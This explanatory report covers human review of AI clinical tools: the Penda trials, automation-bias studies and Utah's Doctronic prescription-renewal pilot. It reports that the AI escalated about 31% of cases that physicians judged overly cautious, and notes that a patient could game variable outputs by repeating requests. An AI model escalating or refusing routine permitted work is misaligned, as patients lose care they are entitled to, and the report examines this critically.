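Penda had to adjust the thresholds to prevent alert fatigue, where people see so many warnings that they stop reading them. In early tests the tool raised red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished typing.

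Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the alerts. The tool also ran for the others, but they did not see its alerts. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of the notes. After a first month of training and adjustment, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits.

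The alerts had much less effect on their own. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Sorting by colour can still leave errors behind. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, grouped by the final colour the model gave that part of the visit.

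| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

If Penda had sent only the red visits to a senior colleague, nobody would have reviewed the green ones again, and a third of those had a treatment error. The colour did not distinguish good choices of tests from bad ones. Some of these errors are matters of opinion, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

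OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better than it was.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a generative AI decision support tool benefited patients. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officers did not.

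After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the effect, probably because the two groups saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. The trial therefore neither demonstrated nor ruled out a modest benefit. Notes were better with the tool, as in the earlier study, but antibiotic prescribing was no more accurate.

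The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Reviewers can therefore err by dismissing good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

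Patients can be seriously harmed when clinicians dismiss or miss alerts. During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements.

### Do reviewers notice wrong drafts?

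The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial of automation bias among physicians, lists several likely causes, including long shifts, overconfidence in technology, and a feeling that someone else is partly responsible. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

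NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the advice. Those given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

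The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a course of this length. It doesn't show how much, because the comparison group received correct advice, and some of the gap between the groups may come from that help. A third group with no advice would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of correct advice, and a group without the course would have shown whether training reduced the harm.

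PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that is closer to everyday sign-off. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions.

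epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. All but one of them sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

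If those ranges describe the individual drafts, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would wrongly credit the second group with catching the error.

The same figures imply that only 25% to 35% of the physicians caught each error. If reviewers of the 10,000 drafts in the earlier example caught 30% of the harmful ones, they would stop 60 and let 140 through. At a catch rate of 60%, they would let 80 through. Reading only the least certain fifth of the drafts at 60% would let 128 through, which is still better than reading all of them at 30%. Reviewers with a fifth of the drafts might well reach the higher rate, since they could spend five times as long on each one.

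The simulation was small, and the physicians may have been less careful because no real patients were at risk. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. If 2% of drafts were harmful, a doctor who reads 25 a day would get a harmful one about every two days, and it is harder to stay alert for errors that rare.

Careful checking also uses up the time that drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the first large-scale study of an online patient portal that uses AI to draft physicians' replies. The study found that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave physicians with more editing. A hospital that justifies a drafting tool by the time it saves therefore gives its doctors a reason to skim the drafts instead of checking them carefully.

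### Who answers for an approved error

Medical bodies generally hold that a licensed clinician must remain responsible for decisions about a patient's care. Vedadi and colleagues point out that regulations around the world already require this for diagnosis and treatment, and they designed g-AMIE to comply. A language model can only partly match a clinician's ability to question the patient and notice what the record leaves out, and it cannot lose a licence for negligence. Patients also need someone who can explain a decision and correct it if it is wrong.

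Critics reply that a clinician's signature can shift the blame without making anyone safer, the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe. If reviewers catch 30% of harmful drafts, each of the 140 that reach patients will have a clinician's approval in the log. The supplier can cite that approval even though the clinician may have had only seconds to read each draft.

The critics are right that approval alone is no evidence of safety. But their argument supports measuring the catch rate and dividing responsibility accordingly more than it supports removing review, because the same clinicians stopped 60 harmful drafts. A hospital that knows its reviewers catch 30% of errors can't reasonably tell a court that sign-off made the system safe. A supplier also can't rely on review to excuse an error rate too high for any reviewer to keep up with.

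A third position is that mandatory review can prevent patients from getting care. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. If a physician had to spend two minutes approving the plan for each visit, Penda would need over 33 hours of physician time daily.

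The harm caused by a review backlog depends on what happens to patients while they wait. Suppose 2% of a clinic's 10,000 drafts are harmful, and its reviewers can read only 6,000. If they catch 60% of the harmful drafts they read, 48 still reach patients, and 4,000 patients get no answer. If the drafts renew blood pressure tablets, running out of treatment may do more harm than the 80 harmful drafts among the unread 4,000 would have done. If they set chemotherapy doses, a day's delay is usually safer than an unchecked dose.

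This argument also requires evidence that the AI helps patients when no clinician checks it. The Penda trial doesn't provide that evidence, because a clinical officer made every decision, and even then the tool did not significantly reduce treatment failures. Where physicians are scarce, nurses or clinical officers could approve routine items and pass the rest to a physician. This would keep a person responsible and cost less than having a physician approve every item.

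### Ways to improve review

One remedy is for the clinician to form a judgement before she sees the output. In the lisinopril example, the doctor would look at the readings and blood results, enter "no increase, repeat potassium", and only then see the model's draft. The software would prompt her to resolve any difference. This prevents her from accepting the draft without first forming her own view, but she can still change her mind for the worse, as some physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

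Penda's tool also uses this order, which may be one reason its clinicians tended to resist advice rather than accept it blindly. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used the same order at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and assessed both versions without knowing which was which. A hospital could use the same blinded comparison to find out whether a model's advice improves its own clinicians' plans. The drawback of drafting first is that the clinician does the full work every time, so it makes most sense for high-impact actions.

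Warnings from other models can also help. In a later randomised trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial can't show which part of the display helped.

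Seeded errors are false drafts that a hospital plants among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security staff are tested similarly, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Suppose a hospital adds 100 harmful drafts to 10,000 real ones, and reviewers catch 30 of them. If reviewers also stop 60 real harmful drafts, the hospital can estimate that there were about 200 real harmful drafts in total (60 ÷ 0.3) and that 140 got through. The planted drafts need to be about as hard to spot as real mistakes, and the software must block them even if a reviewer approves them. Biro's simulation shows that the method can measure performance, but it is less certain that regular seeding also keeps reviewers alert to a language model's errors.

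Workload caps limit how many drafts a clinician may review in a shift. If a hospital allows 60 hours for 10,000 drafts, each draft gets about 22 seconds, roughly what the doctor in the enoxaparin example spent. Spending a minute on each would take 167 hours, so the hospital would have to pay for more reviewers or let the system write fewer drafts. The evidence for caps is indirect. Physicians in the g-AMIE study found reviewing and editing demanding. They also took slightly longer over g-AMIE's notes than over the human interviewers' notes, which were less wordy. Shorter drafts might therefore help as much as fewer drafts.

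Adding a second reviewer is better supported by evidence from other fields. Vedadi and colleagues cite radiology research in which multiple readers improved accuracy and safety but had a considerably heavier mental workload. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of harmful drafts, 32 of the 200 get past both. If each catches 30%, 98 get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the draft, or if both miss the same kinds of error. Two reviewers will also disagree often, as the physicians who rated Penda's visits did, so the hospital has to decide in advance who settles disagreements and what happens to the patient's order in the meantime.

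## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is running the first known US test of gradually removing human approval from prescribing. Doctronic, a telehealth company, supplies an AI system that renews prescriptions. Under the plan, physicians first approve every renewal, then check renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and finally check only a sample.

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a licensing agency to set a rule aside for one company for a limited time. Unlike the UK's AI Airlock, which is also a regulatory sandbox, this scheme lets a company do something the law would otherwise forbid. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the service in January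 2026.

### What the system may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title, covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, which are drugs with a risk of abuse, such as opioids. A renewal works as follows:

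1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.
3. A chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
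4. The system recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal back to one. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Three phases, and the one reached so far

| Phase | Renewals covered in the original agreement | Physician review |
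|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Physicians also handle escalated cases in every phase. The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pharmacies must now fill 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines before that group can move to phase 2, and the office must approve the move.

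Physicians were approving every renewal when early reports gave the impression that the system already worked alone. Fortune (2026) reported in January that no doctor was required, and the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, used the phrase "autonomous AI". The pilot was still in phase 1 in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A Hungarian report, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), described the same arrangement in October.

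The agreement's first term ended that month. The agreement does not renew automatically, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it. In November, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as open to patients.

### The results so far

In May the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases.

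| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 |

The 65 cases in the upper right, about 6.5% of the total (0.72 × 0.09), matter most for safety because the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted to know more first. In phase 2, the pharmacy would have received those renewals before the physician looked at them. Many would probably have done no harm, because a request for more information does not mean the drug was wrong for the patient.

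The AI and the physicians agreed in about 848 of the 1,000 cases. But both chose renewal most of the time, so they would have agreed in about 606 by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is therefore 0.61.

Doctronic publicly cites a higher figure, 97% agreement with human doctors. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of the recommended renewals at least one physician agreed with the AI. This standard is easy to meet, because if two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, at least one would approve about 99%, while both would approve only 83%. Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first physician had not agreed with the AI, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

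Doctronic also reports 99.2% agreement on treatment plans in its study of 500 urgent-care consultations. That figure does not measure how well the system handles renewals of long-term medicines.

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made between January and September, or less than 26%, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of data that KUER, a Utah radio station, published on 22 October. The summary does not define "completed". The 2,317 requests may include those from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list, which would explain why the share is so much lower than 72%.

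If each completed request led to a filled prescription, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250, because three would need 750 in total. Under the original rule, the whole pilot would have passed its threshold long before.

The same data include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is about 2% if physicians reviewed 600 renewals, and more if they reviewed fewer. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but while physicians approve every renewal, that result doesn't show what would have happened without them.

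### What 250 reviews can show

If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. A system that made a dangerous recommendation in 1 case out of 500 would have about a 61% chance of making none in 250. The 1.2% limit assumes that the physicians recognise every dangerous renewal. If they notice only 60%, the limit rises to about 2%.

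Counting prescriptions by drug group makes the test larger, but a group can contain very different drugs. The agreement's cardiovascular group includes more than 30 drugs, from common statins to sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure treatment. If only five of the 250 prescriptions were for sacubitril-valsartan, the group could advance with almost no evidence about that drug.

The agreement rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a man asks to renew metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys are failing. A blood test at another clinic last month showed that his kidney function had fallen sharply, but nobody has told him. Surescripts shows only that he collects his tablets on time, and he tells the chatbot that he feels well, so the AI recommends renewal. A physician who reads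 the same information may well agree, and the case counts as agreement. Running the AI again would not reveal the mistake, because every run would lack the blood test result.

Even a physician with complete information may be swayed by seeing the AI's recommendation first, which is known as automation bias. In a more independent test, physicians would interview a sample of patients, with access to their medical records, before seeing the AI's decision. The state has begun an independent review, but Nonalgorithmic reports that it relies on ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

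The agreement sets no numerical pass mark for any of its measures. Doctronic must report how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree and how often the pharmacy receives the prescription. In later phases, it must also report escalations by patients and pharmacists, patient satisfaction and speed.

None of these measures tests repeatability, and neither the state nor Doctronic has published results from repeated runs. Suppose the system would renew a borderline prescription in seven out of ten runs and escalate it in the other three. A physician who reviews one run and agrees with the renewal cannot see that the decision was partly chance. A patient could also exploit the variation by repeating a request. If the system would renew her prescription in only 30% of runs, three requests would give her about a 66% chance of at least one renewal, unless the software blocked repeat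 requests.

Doctronic could test the decision step without involving more patients by submitting each of the first 250 saved interviews five times. Testing the whole conversation would require simulated patients, because the chatbot might ask different questions in each run. The agreement requires the company to log every decision point, so some of the necessary data should already exist.

The agreement also does not require the count of 250 to start again after Doctronic changes the system. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overly cautious. That could help some of the 87 patients in every 1,000 whom the system escalated unnecessarily, but it could also add to the 65.

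### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is not clerical work, because each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

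The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI asks about the same matters a physician would, and that officials can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Its main argument was that the service already meets the standard of care because a physician reviews every decision in phase 1.

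That is a good answer for phase 1, but it does not address phases 2 and 3, when the physician's review comes too late to stop a renewal or does not happen. The board's point about reassessment applies most strongly to those phases.

The two sides have since moved closer. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the state office, and the office removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, which is used for headaches.

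### Missing records and the case for access

The strongest argument for the pilot is that many people cannot easily see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, at least part of all but five Utah counties has a shortage of primary care physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also cites research linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

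These deaths are a reason to try the system, but their number doesn't show how many lives it could save, because people also stop taking medicines due to side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Doctronic estimates that difficulty in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because Doctronic would measure most outcomes in later phases.

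The memo also considers whether the system should have to see a patient's full health record. Utah pharmacists can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill of many medicines without a prescriber's approval, and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review. Requiring full records would therefore hold the AI to a higher standard than some existing services. But the memo concedes that past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service treats.

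As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline for a reason. It argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is only partly true. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests, and the memo itself proposes blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

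For the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memo proposes asking patients about bleeding before every refill, requiring a physician visit at about 90 days and having current laboratory results on file. The state's later list of changes to the contract mentions the removal of flecainide but none of these conditions.

Jaiswal and colleagues write in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that escalation rules cannot easily make up for missing records, because "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

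### Responsibility and a licence for AI

Every renewal carries a physician's name. In the agreement, the state promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against clinicians who only lend their names to the AI's renewals and do not deal with the patient. The licensing system therefore gives patients less protection than the state suggests in its FAQ, which describes licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the company carries malpractice insurance.

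Doctronic's terms of service also denied liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The FAQ now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, but Jaiswal and colleagues reported in August that Doctronic's terms still capped damages and required arbitration.

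Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised the question of accountability in a March commentary. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises her other concerns, including the lack of performance data and the loss of visits at which doctors provide preventive care. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns of "scope creep", where approval of one narrow use leads to much wider ones. A vendor may also change an accepted tool substantially without the same scrutiny.

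Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes requiring AI systems that act like clinicians to have a licence based on common standards. He told the Associated Press that he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet requirements as rigorous as the training and testing of doctors (KSL, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

A licence could fill some of the gaps in the Utah agreement by setting numerical pass marks and requiring outside examiners. It would have to differ from a doctor's licence in at least two ways. Examiners would run each case several times, and the licence would apply to one version of the system, with a new examination after major changes.

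### The FDA and the spread of state waivers

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. In January the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the matter was outside its remit, Becker's reported. By July it had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives treat their system as part of medical practice, which states regulate. They would not tell the AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

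The FDA's position may be harder to maintain if the pilot moves to phase 2, which would take the system from supervised to autonomous action on the grid in the agency's August discussion paper.

Utah has approved more pilots, including one in which Legion Health may renew some psychiatric medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements announced on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, and its system screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use patients' questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first. The third agreement covers Nolla's acne app, which, unlike Doctronic, can start a new treatment.

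Utah has changed its process since the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews, HealthDay reports. Outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. The state has signed broader agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

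Doctronic has held talks with officials in Arizona, Missouri, Texas and Wyoming. The company says Texas and Wyoming have regulatory relief programmes similar to Utah's. The reports describe no agreement to let its system renew prescriptions in those states.
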